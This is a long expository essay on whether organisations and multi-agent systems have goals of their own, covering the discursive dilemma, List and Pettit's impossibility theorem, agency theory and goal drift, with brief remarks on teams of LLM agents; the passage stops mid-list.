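# Do groups have stable goals? How the objectives of organisations and multi-agent systems form and drift

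## What it means for a group to have a goal

A group's goals are the outcomes that a firm, charity, government department or other collective works towards, such as a profit, a cure or an election win. Newspapers routinely report that a bank wants to expand or that a ministry hopes to cut waiting times. Some scholars hold that a group can have goals of its own, while others hold that only its members have any. The answer bears on whether a group founded for one purpose is likely to be serving it thirty years later. The same questions now come up about teams of AI programs that work on a task with little human direction.

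Groups sometimes do what none of their members wanted. In *The Abilene Paradox* (1974), Jerry Harvey describes a 104°F Sunday in Coleman, Texas, when four members of his family were at home with dominoes, lemonade and a fan. His father-in-law proposed driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner at a cafeteria, and the other three agreed. They drove through a dust storm in a car without air conditioning and ate badly. Four hours later they found out that nobody had wanted to go, including the father-in-law, who had suggested the trip only because he thought the visitors might be bored.

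Harvey tells a costlier version about a small industrial company, the Ozyx Corporation. Its president, vice-president for research and research manager each privately told a consultant that a large research project would fail because the technology it needed was not available, and that funding it put the company at risk. None of them had told the other two. The president worried that the vice-president might quit, the vice-president expected to be fired for raising doubts, and the manager wrote progress reports ambiguous enough for both superiors to interpret as they liked. At the budget meeting they praised the project and voted unanimously to fund it for another year. The company later missed a payroll and went through two years of cutbacks.

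Harvey argues that organisations in this condition act against what they really want and so defeat their own purposes. He assumes that an organisation wants whatever its members privately agree on. But Ozyx's goal could also be inferred from what the three managers did. Every report and meeting helped to keep the peace among them, and the project survived as a by-product, so perhaps the company was pursuing harmony at the top, though nobody there would have named that as its aim. Or perhaps the company had no goal in this case, and the three managers were only protecting their positions.

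Choosing among these readings requires a definition of a goal. *Organizational goals*, a review of management research by Kotlar, De Massis and colleagues (2018), defines organisational goals as desired outcomes that can guide action and serve to appraise performance. This definition is hard to apply to a group because it is unclear who desires the outcome. A more neutral definition is that a goal is what a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, and a side effect is anything else the behaviour causes. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether the system would try to restore an outcome if circumstances removed it. For example, a busy hospital fills the nearby streets with parked cars. If a new tram line emptied the streets, nobody at the hospital would try to fill them again, but if a rival hospital drew away its patients, the managers would try to get them back. By this test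 the Ozyx project looks like a side effect, because any of the three managers would have lost their reason for supporting it on learning what the other two thought.

### Stated and operative goals

A group's stated goal is what it says it is for, in its charter, mission statement or instructions, while its operative goal is what its decisions and spending are organised to bring about. The sociologist Charles Perrow drew this distinction in *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961), where he called stated goals "official goals" and described operative goals as the ones that operating policies reflect. He complained that most studies of complex organisations took official statements at face value, if they mentioned goals at all.

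Stated goals tend to be vague, and Kerr (1995) argues in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* that this is because specific goals attract opposition. A politician who declares that all Americans are entitled to health care offends almost nobody, but one who adds where the money will come from and which other aims will have to wait loses votes. Kerr also describes a gap between stated goals and rewards in universities, where society hopes that professors will teach well but the rewards go almost entirely to research and publication. A university's promotion rules are therefore a better guide than its prospectus to how professors will spend their time.

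Hospital budgets show both how the distinction helps and where it falls short. Nonprofit hospitals in the United States are exempt from most taxes. In return, they must benefit their communities, though federal rules set no minimum amount. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonprofit Hospitals, Tax Benefits, and Charity Care* (2026) cites a study of 2021 data in which community benefits averaged 3.84 per cent of hospital budgets and tax benefits 5.9 per cent. Four in five hospitals spent less on their communities than they gained from their tax status. Another study found that nonprofits spent $2.30 of every $100 in expenses on charity care (free or discounted treatment), compared with $3.80 at for-profit hospitals, a difference that readers would be unlikely to predict from mission statements.

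Another study in the same report controlled for size, location and teaching status and found no significant difference between nonprofits and for-profits. That still does not match the mission statements, but it is much weaker evidence that charity is a pretence. There is also no agreement on what to count. The American Hospital Association's *Nonprofit Hospitals’ Value to Communities 11 Times Their Federal Tax Exemption* (2025) compares $149 billion of community benefits in 2022 with $13.2 billion of forgone federal tax. That comparison leaves out state and local taxes, which made up more than half of the hospitals' total tax benefit in the 2021 estimate that the Congressional Research Service reports. A budget is better evidence of an operative goal than a charter is, but someone still has to decide which budget items reflect the hospital's purpose and which are just operating costs.

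Perrow also argued that an organisation's dominant group shapes its operative goals. In his account, an organisation has to raise capital, win acceptance, secure skills and coordinate its work, and its technology and stage of growth determine which of these tasks is most critical. Whoever handles the critical task gains power, and the operative goals come to reflect the demands of that task, the group's training and careers, and the private purposes for which it uses the organisation. The dominant group might be the trustees in a hospital that desperately needs them to raise money, or the surgeons in one that depends on rare surgical skill.

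### Goals as a way of predicting

If a group's goal shows in what the group does, an observer needs a way to infer the goal from the behaviour. Most later writers on group goals start from the method that the philosopher Daniel Dennett set out in *True Believers* (1981). Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will behave as designed, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, then what it ought to desire, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires.

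The method works on people nearly all the time, and Dennett thinks it works on much else. Someone using it can predict, for example, that a chess computer will not take a knight if it would lose a rook later as a result. Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing further to discover inside it that would make the beliefs real. A decade earlier, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), he had said that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour.

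One worry is that this account attributes goals too easily. Dennett reports an electrician who worked out how to protect a water pump by reasoning that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. If lightning counts as having wants, saying that General Motors has them tells us little. The word "voluminously" helps to distinguish such cases. The electrician gets only one rule from the lightning's supposed desire, but an observer who knows that a person wants to become a doctor can predict years of varied conduct, much of it in situations nobody had foreseen. The useful question about a group is therefore how much of its behaviour an observer can predict from its goal. Experiments would have to show whether this is more than the observer could predict by following the members one at a time.

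Dennett's rule of ascribing to a system the desires it ought to have is usually harder to apply to a group than to a person. A person's list starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, but no such list exists for a hospital. Two observers with the same facts will make different predictions if one assumes that the hospital ought to want to heal the poor and the other assumes that it ought to want to stay solvent, and each will be right some of the time.

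### Markets, teams and organisations

Some collectives are better candidates for having goals than others. A market or a crowd has no common procedure for making decisions. In a market, buyers and sellers each pursue their own interests, and the price moves towards the level at which supply matches demand as though someone were steering it. Such an outcome is an as-if goal, a quantity that a system's behaviour raises as though aiming at it, whether or not anyone intends it.

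A team has a task that its members share and know they share, such as getting a piano up a staircase. The task exists in the members' minds and ends if they all go home. An organisation adds formal roles and rules, which can keep directing behaviour when the people change. If a treasurer resigns on Friday, a successor can sign the same cheques on Monday under the same limits. Philosophers call a group a group agent when such an arrangement leads it to form goals and beliefs as a group and to act on them. The family in Coleman was barely a team, but Ozyx had formal roles, a budget and a vote, and it still took a course that no one wanted. Formal structure therefore does not guarantee that a group's decisions reflect anyone's purpose.

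### How a goal holds or shifts

A group's goal is stable if a description of its operative goal keeps predicting what the group does as time passes and circumstances change. A group's conduct may vary a great deal even if its goal is stable. When Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes for the old and the poor, began in 1965, many more patients had insurance and the need for charity care fell. A hospital that provided less free treatment in 1970 than in 1960 may have had the same aims in both years.

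The description of a group's goal also has to be narrow enough that the group's behaviour could show it to be false. "Promoting the health of the community" fits almost anything a hospital might do, so a goal described that way will always look stable. "Treating the uninsured of this county" would be false if the hospital turned those patients away. The choice of description also settles some historical disputes about whether a group's goal changed. An American charity founded to fight polio later took up other diseases. This was a new goal if the original one was to defeat polio, but only a new means if the goal was to fight disease.

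Sociologists have names for some of the ways a group's goals change. Goal drift is a gradual change in a group's operative goal without anyone deciding to change it. In goal displacement, a form of drift, a means such as rules, funds or survival becomes the end. Kerr finds this among students. Grades began as a way to help knowledge pass from teacher to pupil, but students now pursue the grades themselves because graduate schools and employers reward them. Goal succession is the deliberate adoption of a new goal once the old one has been reached or become impossible. The difference between drift and succession matters to anyone who has given money or labour to a group, because succession normally involves a decision that people can contest, and drift may not.

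Underneath these labels, the members' part in a change can take only a few forms. Suppose that five trustees decide what share of a hospital's surplus goes to free care. Three would give 60 per cent and two would give 10. Let p stand for each trustee's preferred share and w for the weight that trustee carries, with the weights adding up to one. If the board settles on a weighted average, the share G is

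G = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ + w₅p₅

With equal weights, G is 40 per cent. It can fall to 30 by three routes:

- A member changes their mind. One of the three generous trustees comes round to 10 per cent.
- The weights change. The two frugal trustees take over the finance committee and now carry 60 per cent of the weight between them, though nobody's opinion has moved.
- The membership changes. A generous trustee retires and a frugal one arrives.

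The accounts would look the same in all three cases, but a donor who wanted the old policy back would have to persuade someone in the first, reform the committee in the second and watch appointments in the third. How much each change shifts the policy depends on the aggregation rule, which is the procedure for combining members' views. If the same board chose between 60 and 10 per cent by majority vote, with the votes weighted in the same way, any one of these changes would cut the share from 60 per cent to 10. A group's goal can drift in any of these ways, and the third is perhaps the easiest to miss, because years of retirements and appointments can remake a board without anyone ever proposing at a meeting to change its purpose.

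Some groups now consist partly or wholly of software. An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that someone has given a role, tools and the ability to act over many steps. Several agents can divide a job, with one planning, others writing code and another checking the results. Alignment is the match between what an agent or group pursues and what its designers, or the people it affects, want it to pursue. Most work on alignment has concerned single models. A team's stated goal is usually written in its instructions, but its operative goal has to be inferred from its conduct, as with a hospital.

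The main theories disagree about where a group's goals reside. On one view, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have developed most fully, goals can belong to the group itself, because its procedures may commit it to aims that differ from its members' aims. A second view places them in the members alone. Kotlar and colleagues recount that Richard Cyert and James March wrote in 1963 that people have goals and collectivities do not, so a firm's goals result from bargaining among shareholders, managers, employees and others. The third view locates them outside the group, in the competition it faces. Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central perspective and debates in organization theory*, describe a debate over whether organisational forms change because organisations adapt or because their surroundings select among them, and this view takes the second position.

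## The view that a group can have goals of its own

Philosophers who hold this view agree that a company can act only through the people in it. But they claim that some ways of organising people turn individual acts into the company's own decisions, and that these decisions can differ from what its people want.

Peter French gave an early version of the argument in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). In French's account, a corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts: a chart of posts and levels that shows who answers to whom, and a set of rules, usually part of company policy, for recognising which decisions count as the corporation's. French combined this with the philosopher Donald Davidson's idea that someone is the agent of an event if it can be truly described as something they did intentionally. One event can have many true descriptions. Suppose three directors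 raise their hands to approve the purchase of a factory, each for a different personal reason. If the chart gives them authority over property and the purchase follows company policy, their vote can also be truly described as the corporation buying a factory for its own reasons.

A sceptic can accept all this and reply that the corporation's reasons are only its directors' reasons, issued in its name. Defenders of group agency answer by asking what any agent, human or not, has to be like. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) states three conditions from joint work with Philip Pettit. An agent has states that represent how things are (its beliefs), states that represent how it would like things to be (its goals), and the ability to act on its surroundings to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. List allows that even a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting these conditions.

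*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) also requires an agent to cope with more than one kind of change. By this standard, a sunflower that turns with the sun is not an agent, but a robot that stands fallen bottles upright is one if it can adjust to bottles of different sizes in different places. Pettit applies the same test to groups of people. Strangers on a beach who form a chain to reach a drowning child act together, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A church or a company, by contrast, has standing procedures for deciding what to do in situations its members have not met before.

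Anthony Quinton objected in the 1970s that talk of group goals is metaphor, and that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means only that most industrial workers are. List (2021) replies in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that economists model firms as rational agents, and scholars of international relations model states the same way. If social scientists cannot explain a collective's behaviour without treating it as an agent, they have a provisional reason to think that it is one. The strength of this reply depends on the quality of the models. Pettit answers Quinton without relying on social science, by describing a case in which a group decides on something that every member opposes.

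### The discursive dilemma

The case grew out of a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts. Two of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and two may find that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, while only one judge finds both and so holds the defendant liable. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, applies the puzzle to an employee-owned company. The employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device that guards against electrocution. They have agreed to give it up only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Three employees vote as follows.

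| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee doubts one of the three premises and so, reasoning correctly, rejects the sacrifice. But because they doubt different premises, each premise passes by two votes to one. If the chair asks only the final question, the employees keep their pay rise, but if the chair holds a vote on each premise and accepts the conclusion that follows, the company buys the device. Pettit points out that the chair can then announce that the company's intention is fixed at a moment when no member intends the company to buy the device. The members will then form intentions to play their parts, but these are effects of the company's intention and cannot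 constitute it.

The employees could also keep their vote against the sacrifice and overturn one of the premises, for example by declaring that the danger is not serious. The company would then hold a view about the danger that two of its three members reject. The four majority views cannot all be true, so any consistent set of answers must contradict the majority on at least one question. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group that adopts the majority view on every question cannot be sure that its views will be consistent.

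### The impossibility theorem

One might hope that a cleverer rule than majority voting would avoid the trouble. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that no rule does so while keeping some features that make majority voting attractive. In their setting two or more people judge some connected claims, including P, Q, "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q". Each person's judgments are complete (for every claim, they accept it or its denial), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from what they accept). The group's judgments must have the same properties, and the aggregation rule must meet three conditions:

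- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of such judgments.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap opinions with one another, so nobody's view has extra weight.
- Systematicity: the group's view of a claim depends only on which members accept that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

No rule satisfies all of these conditions. Suppose a group has three members, and the first accepts both P and Q, the second only P and the third only Q. Then P has two supporters, Q has two, and the denial of "P and Q" also has two. Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, since P and Q together imply "P and Q". If it accepts none, it must accept "P and Q" by completeness, because it has refused the denial. But "P and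 Q" implies P, which it has refused. List and Pettit extend the argument to groups of any size above one.

Real groups do reach consistent positions, and List and Pettit describe what these groups give up to do so. Many companies give up anonymity by letting directors settle conflicts, subject to the risk of a shareholder revolt. The chair who takes votes only on the premises gives up systematicity, because the members' opinions on the final question no longer count. That works as long as the members agree on which questions come first, but they may disagree, since one person can treat as a premise what another treats as a conclusion.

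A group can also do without universal domain if its members' opinions happen to follow a certain pattern. Majority voting gives consistent results for an odd number of people if they can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's views match that person's, which are consistent. The three employees cannot be lined up this way, because each is the lone dissenter on one premise and all three would have to stand at an end of the row.

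The remaining practical option is to give up completeness and leave some questions unanswered. A group with k questions to settle avoids contradiction if it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. The employees have four questions, so they need more than three-quarters support, which means all three must agree. They would agree to refuse the sacrifice, but the company would have no view on whether anyone was in danger of electrocution. A group that often has no view cannot get much done. Unless its members' opinions align, a group that insists on answering every question will sometimes hold a position that most of them reject.

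### Why a group might be steadier than its members

Few groups vote on all their premises at once, but Pettit argues that any group with a purpose faces the dilemma over time, as its old decisions begin to bear on new ones. For example, a political party might vote in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. Two members oppose higher taxes. One of them would cut other spending to pay for defence, and the other would cut defence to spend more elsewhere. A third member would raise taxes to spend more on both. Each member's budget balances, but a majority in September favours the extra spending, and the party's earlier votes have ruled out the money for it.

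If the party followed every vote, Pettit says, it would become a "laughing-stock" among its followers and the wider electorate. It can occasionally revoke an earlier decision, but nobody could take it seriously if it did so every time. So the votes in March and June usually have to settle the matter in September, against the wishes of two members out of three. Being bound by its earlier votes makes the party steadier than a running poll of its members would be. The pressure comes from people who remember what the party said and care whether it keeps its word, so a committee that meets in private and publishes nothing should face less of it.

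The order of the questions also matters. If the party had voted first on defence and on other spending, both increases would have passed, and its own record would then have committed it to raising taxes, which two of the three members oppose. Past commitments can keep a group on course, but the course may owe a good deal to what happened to come up first. (Voting cycles, in which majority preferences run in a circle, are a related problem.)

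Commitments of this kind can outlast the people who made them. In Pettit's later account, a group agent has settled ways of revising its beliefs and goals that persist even as its members change. Morrison and Mota likewise describe a "corporate mind" made up of long-lived beliefs and intentions that drive what an organisation does. If the party's members were replaced one by one and each new member accepted the minutes, the March decision would eventually bind a party in which nobody had voted for it.

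New members who inherit a group's goal would not have to like it. Pettit requires only that members knowingly go along with their roles, and in his view even workers who join a company because the alternative is starvation meet that requirement. A goal can therefore last in an organisation whose staff are indifferent to it, as long as they keep doing their jobs.

Somebody still has to say what the group's goals are. Pettit starts from Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a company of merchants could become an agent by letting one spokesperson settle its aims and assign its members their tasks. The company's aims are whatever the spokesperson says they are, because the members have agreed to act on what the spokesperson says. Few groups have such a spokesperson, and the dilemma prevents a simple majority from filling the role, so the members have to construct a common voice. One method is a straw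 vote, in which the members vote on each issue as it arises and check the result against their earlier votes. If the votes conflict, the members identify the smallest set that clash and discuss which to give up. If nobody will give way, the group may have to dissolve.

A group with a voice can also make commitments. Someone who says they intend to help a friend move house, and then does not turn up, can say either that they misread their own mind or that they changed it. A group cannot use the first excuse, because its intention was whatever its authorised voice said it was. It can give up the second by making a pledge, if it places enough value on a reputation for keeping its word.

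Pettit limits pledges to intentions. A group cannot pledge to keep a belief, because evidence may count against it, or to keep a desire, because the thing desired may lose what made it attractive. By this reasoning, a hospital could pledge to keep its emergency department open for ten years, but not to go on wanting to help the poor.

The authorised voice has its authority only because members act on it, so a hospital's mission statement has no authority if the finance committee ignores it. This answers what seems to be a difficulty for the view that the authorised voice fixes a group's goals, since hospital budgets suggest that the mission statement does not settle what a hospital is for.

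### Groups as artificial agents

None of the three conditions for agency requires a brain. List treats group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, in which people and their procedures take the place of a computer's electronics. Group agents and AI systems both combine information from several sources and must be consistent as wholes to function well.

Groups and AI systems differ in how they relate to individual people. A group's attitudes depend entirely on its members, so List needs the impossibility results to show that the group's attitudes are not simply the members' attitudes. An AI system's designers influence it only causally, much as parents influence a grown child, and nobody would expect the system's attitudes to consist of its designers' attitudes.

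A team of AI agents resembles both, since it is artificial and has members. List observes that researchers on multi-agent systems have mostly studied how the agents interact, and less often whether the whole system becomes an agent. The 2002 theorem applies unchanged to such a team because the proof uses only the pattern of votes, so three programs that vote on connected claims can contradict themselves as a group, just as three judges can.

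List's practical reason for recognising both kinds of agent is that otherwise there may be nobody to hold responsible for a harm. Almost two hundred people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran the ferry, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List would have held the company itself responsible. But List concedes in the 2019 chapter that wanting to blame someone does not prove that there is a group agent to blame.

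### A separate goal or the effect of a voting rule

The same three employees, with the same opinions, buy the safety device under one procedure and keep their money under another. Pettit accepts that the members' judgments and their willingness to follow the procedure together determine the company's judgments. But Quinton's translation still fails, because asking the employees for their positions on the sacrifice would not reveal the company's.

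The vote alone does not show that the company has a goal. If a goal is something that a group would try to restore after losing it, the vote has to lead to more than one purchase. The maker of the device might go bankrupt the day after the meeting. If the vote was only a count, the matter ends there, and all three employees are relieved to get their money back. But if the company recorded its findings and gave a safety officer the job of acting on them, the officer looks for another supplier, and the employees reluctantly go along. The votes are the same in both cases, but the company is pursuing safety as a goal only in the second.

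The example also concerns means more than ends. All three employees presumably want to be safe and decently paid, but they disagree about how dangerous the workplace is, how well the device works and how much they can afford. Pettit says that the 2003 chapter does not explain how a group comes to share a purpose, and he presumes that the members' awareness of one another's intentions can explain it. The company's intention to buy the device is separate from its members' intentions, but the purpose behind it could still be the members' own.

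A similar problem can arise with a group's purposes. The trustees of a charity might ask whether it has done its work at home, whether the need abroad is greater and whether its charter allows it to work there. A majority could say yes to each question even though every trustee opposed the move, so a vote on the premises would give the charity a mission that none of them wanted. The theorem also covers this case, since it applies to any connected claims. It does not establish how often this happens, and Pettit calls the pay-rise example "stylized". Critics such as Lars Moen and Kirk Ludwig argue that the members' own attitudes and actions are enough to explain what groups do.

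In *Group Agency and Individualism*, Carol Rovane (2014) agrees that a group can be an agent in the full sense but doubts that voting can make it one, however carefully the members correct the results. People who vote the same way often do so for different reasons, and those reasons will lead them to vote differently on the next question. The group's decisions are then unlikely to cohere as one person's do. Rovane holds that genuine unity requires people to think and act from a single shared point of view, and that such unity is always "a product of effort and will", in individuals as much as in groups.

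If some of a surgeon's thinking belongs to a transplant team's point of view, the surgeon's remaining point of view covers less than a whole human life. Rovane concludes that there are no natural persons, only agents of various sizes that people have put together. Pettit rejects this in his 2003 chapter, where the individual human being comes first and decides each time whether to act for the group or for themselves.

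Rovane does not claim that her account realistically describes very large groups or most political decisions. She says that the less a group works in the way she describes, the weaker the grounds for calling it an agent. A close-knit research team would qualify more easily than a multinational company. Pettit's straw vote partly meets this standard, because members go back and discuss conflicting votes, but they can settle a conflict without sharing their reasons.

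Pettit's and Rovane's accounts suggest different outcomes when a group's founders retire. If Pettit is right, successors can keep the old goal by accepting the minutes and following the procedures. On Rovane's account, they would also have to adopt the founders' reasons. If each followed the minutes for private reasons instead, they would probably disagree on the first question the minutes did not cover.

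## The view that only members have goals

Pettit and Rovane disagree about what makes a group an agent, but both think some groups are agents. Many economists and some philosophers think none are. In their view, only the people in a firm or charity have goals, and what looks like the group's goal results from those people bargaining, voting and doing their jobs.

### The firm as a set of contracts

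Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, describe a firm as a legal fiction that serves as a "nexus", or meeting point, for contracts among individuals. Workers, lenders, suppliers, shareholders and customers all have agreements with the firm but want different things. Its behaviour results from the balance between their conflicting aims, as a price does in a market. People seldom talk about the wheat market as though it were a person with intentions, and Jensen and Meckling think it is just as much a mistake to talk about firms that way. They call it "seriously misleading" to ask what a firm's objective should be or whether it has a social responsibility. They also regard universities, hospitals, cities and the American federal government as legal fictions.

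Much of Jensen and Meckling's theory concerns what happens when one person, the principal, delegates decisions to another, the agent (a different sense of the word from "group agent"). If both look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes do things the principal would not have chosen. The principal can pay for monitoring, and the agent can pay to provide guarantees, but some loss usually remains. Agency costs are the total of the monitoring, the guarantees and the remaining loss. Jensen and Meckling find such costs wherever people cooperate, and give the writing of their own paper as an example.

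Suppose a manager who owns a whole firm would like a smarter office. The work would cost $100,000 and give the manager $30,000 worth of pleasure, so the manager decides against it. The manager then sells 90 per cent of the shares. The work would now cost the manager only $10,000, because the other shareholders would bear the rest, so the manager goes ahead unless they prevent it. The decision changed because the ownership did, while the manager's tastes stayed the same, though an outsider might conclude that the firm had come to value comfort over profit.

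The comparison with a market leaves out that a hospital, unlike a wheat market, can make contracts such as leases. A nurse who takes a job at a hospital makes a contract with the hospital, and the contract survives when the manager who signed it leaves. Jensen and Meckling can reply that the law treats the hospital as a person for convenience. The power to make contracts does not show that a hospital wants anything, but it gives people a common name and budget to act for, which wheat traders do not have.

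Another objection is that Jensen and Meckling deny that the firm has an objective and then reintroduce one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Against Corporate Contractualism* points out that, if managers are the shareholders' agents, they have a duty to maximise the shareholders' welfare, and any departure from that duty counts as an agency cost. The theory therefore still has a standard for judging the firm's actions. Jensen and Meckling could answer that this standard is the shareholders' goal, not the firm's. But they also treat lenders as principals, and lenders typically prefer safer projects than shareholders do. A manager cannot work out what to aim at from a set of contracts without a reason for putting one group's wishes first.

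### Company acts as acts in roles

Anyone who denies that companies have goals has to explain why people talk about company goals so easily. Kirk Ludwig does this in *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017) by analysing such talk in terms of individuals who act in roles. A banknote can pay for lunch only because people accept that it can, and philosophers call such a function a status function. The post of treasurer also depends on acceptance, but treasurers, unlike banknotes, perform their function partly through their own deliberate acts. Ludwig calls such a post a status role.

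The sentence "the hospital hired forty nurses" is fairly easy to restate in this way. A manager signed forty contracts, and the signatures counted because the trustees, the staff and the courts accept that whoever holds the manager's post may hire people. This leaves no further act for the hospital. Ludwig's earlier paper, *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014), treats a spokesperson's announcement similarly, as an expression of the agency of all the members who take part in the arrangement. Pettit, by contrast, holds that such a spokesperson can help to make the group an agent in its own right.

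Companies are a hard case for Ludwig because their policies can outlast the people who adopt them. A company may have opposed trade unions since 1950 even though nobody who works there now was alive then. On Ludwig's approach, the claim that the company has opposed unions since 1950 would describe a series of people who each took a post, accepted its duties and acted on them.

A group's goals are harder than its acts to restate as facts about its members. In Pettit's example, a safety officer keeps looking for a device that every employee would rather not pay for. One could explain the search without attributing desires to the company by saying that the officer is doing a job and that the employees accept the officer's authority. But this explanation replaces the company's goal with a rule about what the officer must do.

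Even a successful restatement might not show that groups lack goals. Physicists can explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules, and the gas still has a temperature. Ludwig's argument is therefore more effective against the idea that a company has a mind over and above its people than against the more modest claim that ascribing goals to a company helps predict what it will do.

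### Members who vote strategically

Lars Moen disputes that more modest claim in *Redundant Group Agency* (2019). He accepts the test List and Pettit take from Dennett, that a group is an agent if treating it as one best predicts and explains its behaviour. But he argues that groups often fail this test because their members do not vote honestly.

The vote on the safety device shows how this can happen. When the employees voted on each premise, the company bought the device only because all three said what they believed. Suppose Employee A, who doubts only that the device would work, foresees the result and falsely says the danger is not serious. A and B then outvote C on that premise, and everyone keeps their pay rise. B or C could also block the purchase with a single lie.

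If all three vote no on every question to be safe, the company reaches a unanimous finding that there is no serious danger, although two of its three employees think there is. It also makes the same decision it would have made by voting only on the purchase. If members care most about the outcome and vote strategically, the outcome follows their wishes under either procedure.

Moen's own example is a political party whose three members all believe that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose policies to reduce emissions, so they vote against the statement about warming to prevent anyone from using it as a premise for such a policy. The party then officially denies something every member believes. List and Pettit require an agent's beliefs to track the evidence as far as possible, so an observer who treats the party as a rational agent will expect it to accept the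 science. The observer can make sense of the denial only by looking at what each member is trying to achieve.

The example is weaker than it looks because the two opponents would win without lying. They are a majority, and both also reject the claim that warming would be a reason to support the policy. Moen suggests that members might still lie as insurance, in case a colleague changes sides. That is possible, but only if they care very little about endorsing a falsehood. In the employees' case, by contrast, one lie decides the result.

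People also deny inconvenient facts. Moen considers a woman named Linda who rejects the evidence on climate change because she does not want to consume less. He replies that Linda is a single agent, with no smaller agents inside her who know the truth and vote against it. This difference is real, but it does not matter to Dennett's test, which concerns only behaviour. If Linda's denial does not disqualify her, one denial should not disqualify the party.

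Moen also describes how a group can reach a conclusion that all its members reject, even though everyone is honest. Suppose a city lets its engineers decide whether a bridge is cracked and its lawyers decide whether a cracked bridge must close. The engineers find a crack but don't think the law requires closure. The lawyers think it does, but doubt that there is a crack. Everybody therefore expects the bridge to stay open, but the city's two findings together require it to close. Moen presents this as a case where an observer of the group would go wrong, but it seems to favour List and Pettit. An observer who knew only the two official findings would predict the closure, while one who asked each person about the bridge would not.

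In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that every voting rule with at least three possible outcomes either lets one person decide everything or sometimes lets a voter get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Franz Dietrich and List later proved a similar result for votes on connected claims. List and Pettit therefore suggest changing what members care about, for example by creating a culture in which people admire honest voting. Moen replies that this makes group agency depend on unusually well-behaved members. Social disapproval also works only if colleagues know what a member really believes and mind the lie, which they may not if they got the result they wanted.

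The argument also applies to larger bodies. *Collective Agency and Positive Political Theory* argues that anyone who treats legislatures, parties and constituent assemblies as agents will miss the importance of strategic voting and agenda control, the power to decide what comes to a vote and when. A member with that power could have settled the party's tax policy in Pettit's example.

### Pettit's reply

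In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), Pettit had already rejected the idea that group agents are redundant. He distinguishes three ways in which group agents might be unreal. Talk of group agency might be only a metaphor, it might be a convenient way of referring to the agency of a particular person or set of people, or it might be unnecessary for explaining the social world, as Moen charges. Pettit argues that group agents are real in all three respects.

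Pettit's earlier work with Frank Jackson suggests how he might answer Moen. They argue that explanations at different levels give complementary information about the same event. The members' motives explain why the employees' company recorded that there was no serious danger, but the record can explain what the company does next. If an insurer asks about the workplace and the company sticks to its record, it will answer that there is no serious danger. An observer could predict that answer without knowing who had lied or why. Moen does not object to this pluralism about explanation, but maintains that strategic behaviour will often make the group-level explanation uninformative.

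How much group agency remains then depends on whether anyone is bound by the record. If the employees reopen the question whenever it suits them, the observer has to follow all three of them to predict what the company will do. If they have to stick to their recorded answers, the company has a lasting position even when a vote was dishonest. Moen's argument is therefore most convincing for small bodies that vote once and dissolve, such as an appointments committee, and less so for organisations where many people act on old decisions without knowing how anyone voted. How often predictions based on the members or on the group's record succeed has to be measured.

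### Goals as constraints and bargains

Critics of group goals still have to explain why firms behave in a fairly orderly way. Herbert Simon offered an explanation in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964). He wanted to avoid treating an organisation as a person without reducing its goals to its members' personal aims. He argues that any real decision has to meet several requirements at once. Someone planning a diet may look for the cheapest food that supplies enough protein and vitamins, or for the most nutritious food within a budget. Cost is the goal in the first description and a constraint in the second, though the meals may be the same. Simon thinks that choosing one requirement as "the" goal is largely arbitrary, and that it is usually more accurate to treat the whole set of constraints as the goal.

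In an organisation these constraints come with the role. A purchasing clerk may have taken the job for the pension, but chooses suppliers by price, quality and delivery date. Personal motives explain why the clerk accepts and keeps the job, but most of the considerations that guide their decisions at work come from the role. Profit may be among the constraints only for people near the top, and it affects the clerk indirectly, by limiting what they can pay for a box of screws.

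Simon's account does not explain who sets the constraints. Cyert and March argue in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that the constraints come out of bargaining within a coalition. Kotlar and colleagues list production, inventory, sales, market share and profitability among the resulting goals. They say that shareholders tend to press for profit, non-owner top managers for growth, and production managers for productivity.

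Such a coalition rarely settles its disagreements. Cyert and March describe several arrangements that let it carry on without doing so:

- Side payments keep people in the coalition. They can take the form of money, but also of authority or a promise about policy, such as an undertaking to the head of research that the laboratory will not move.
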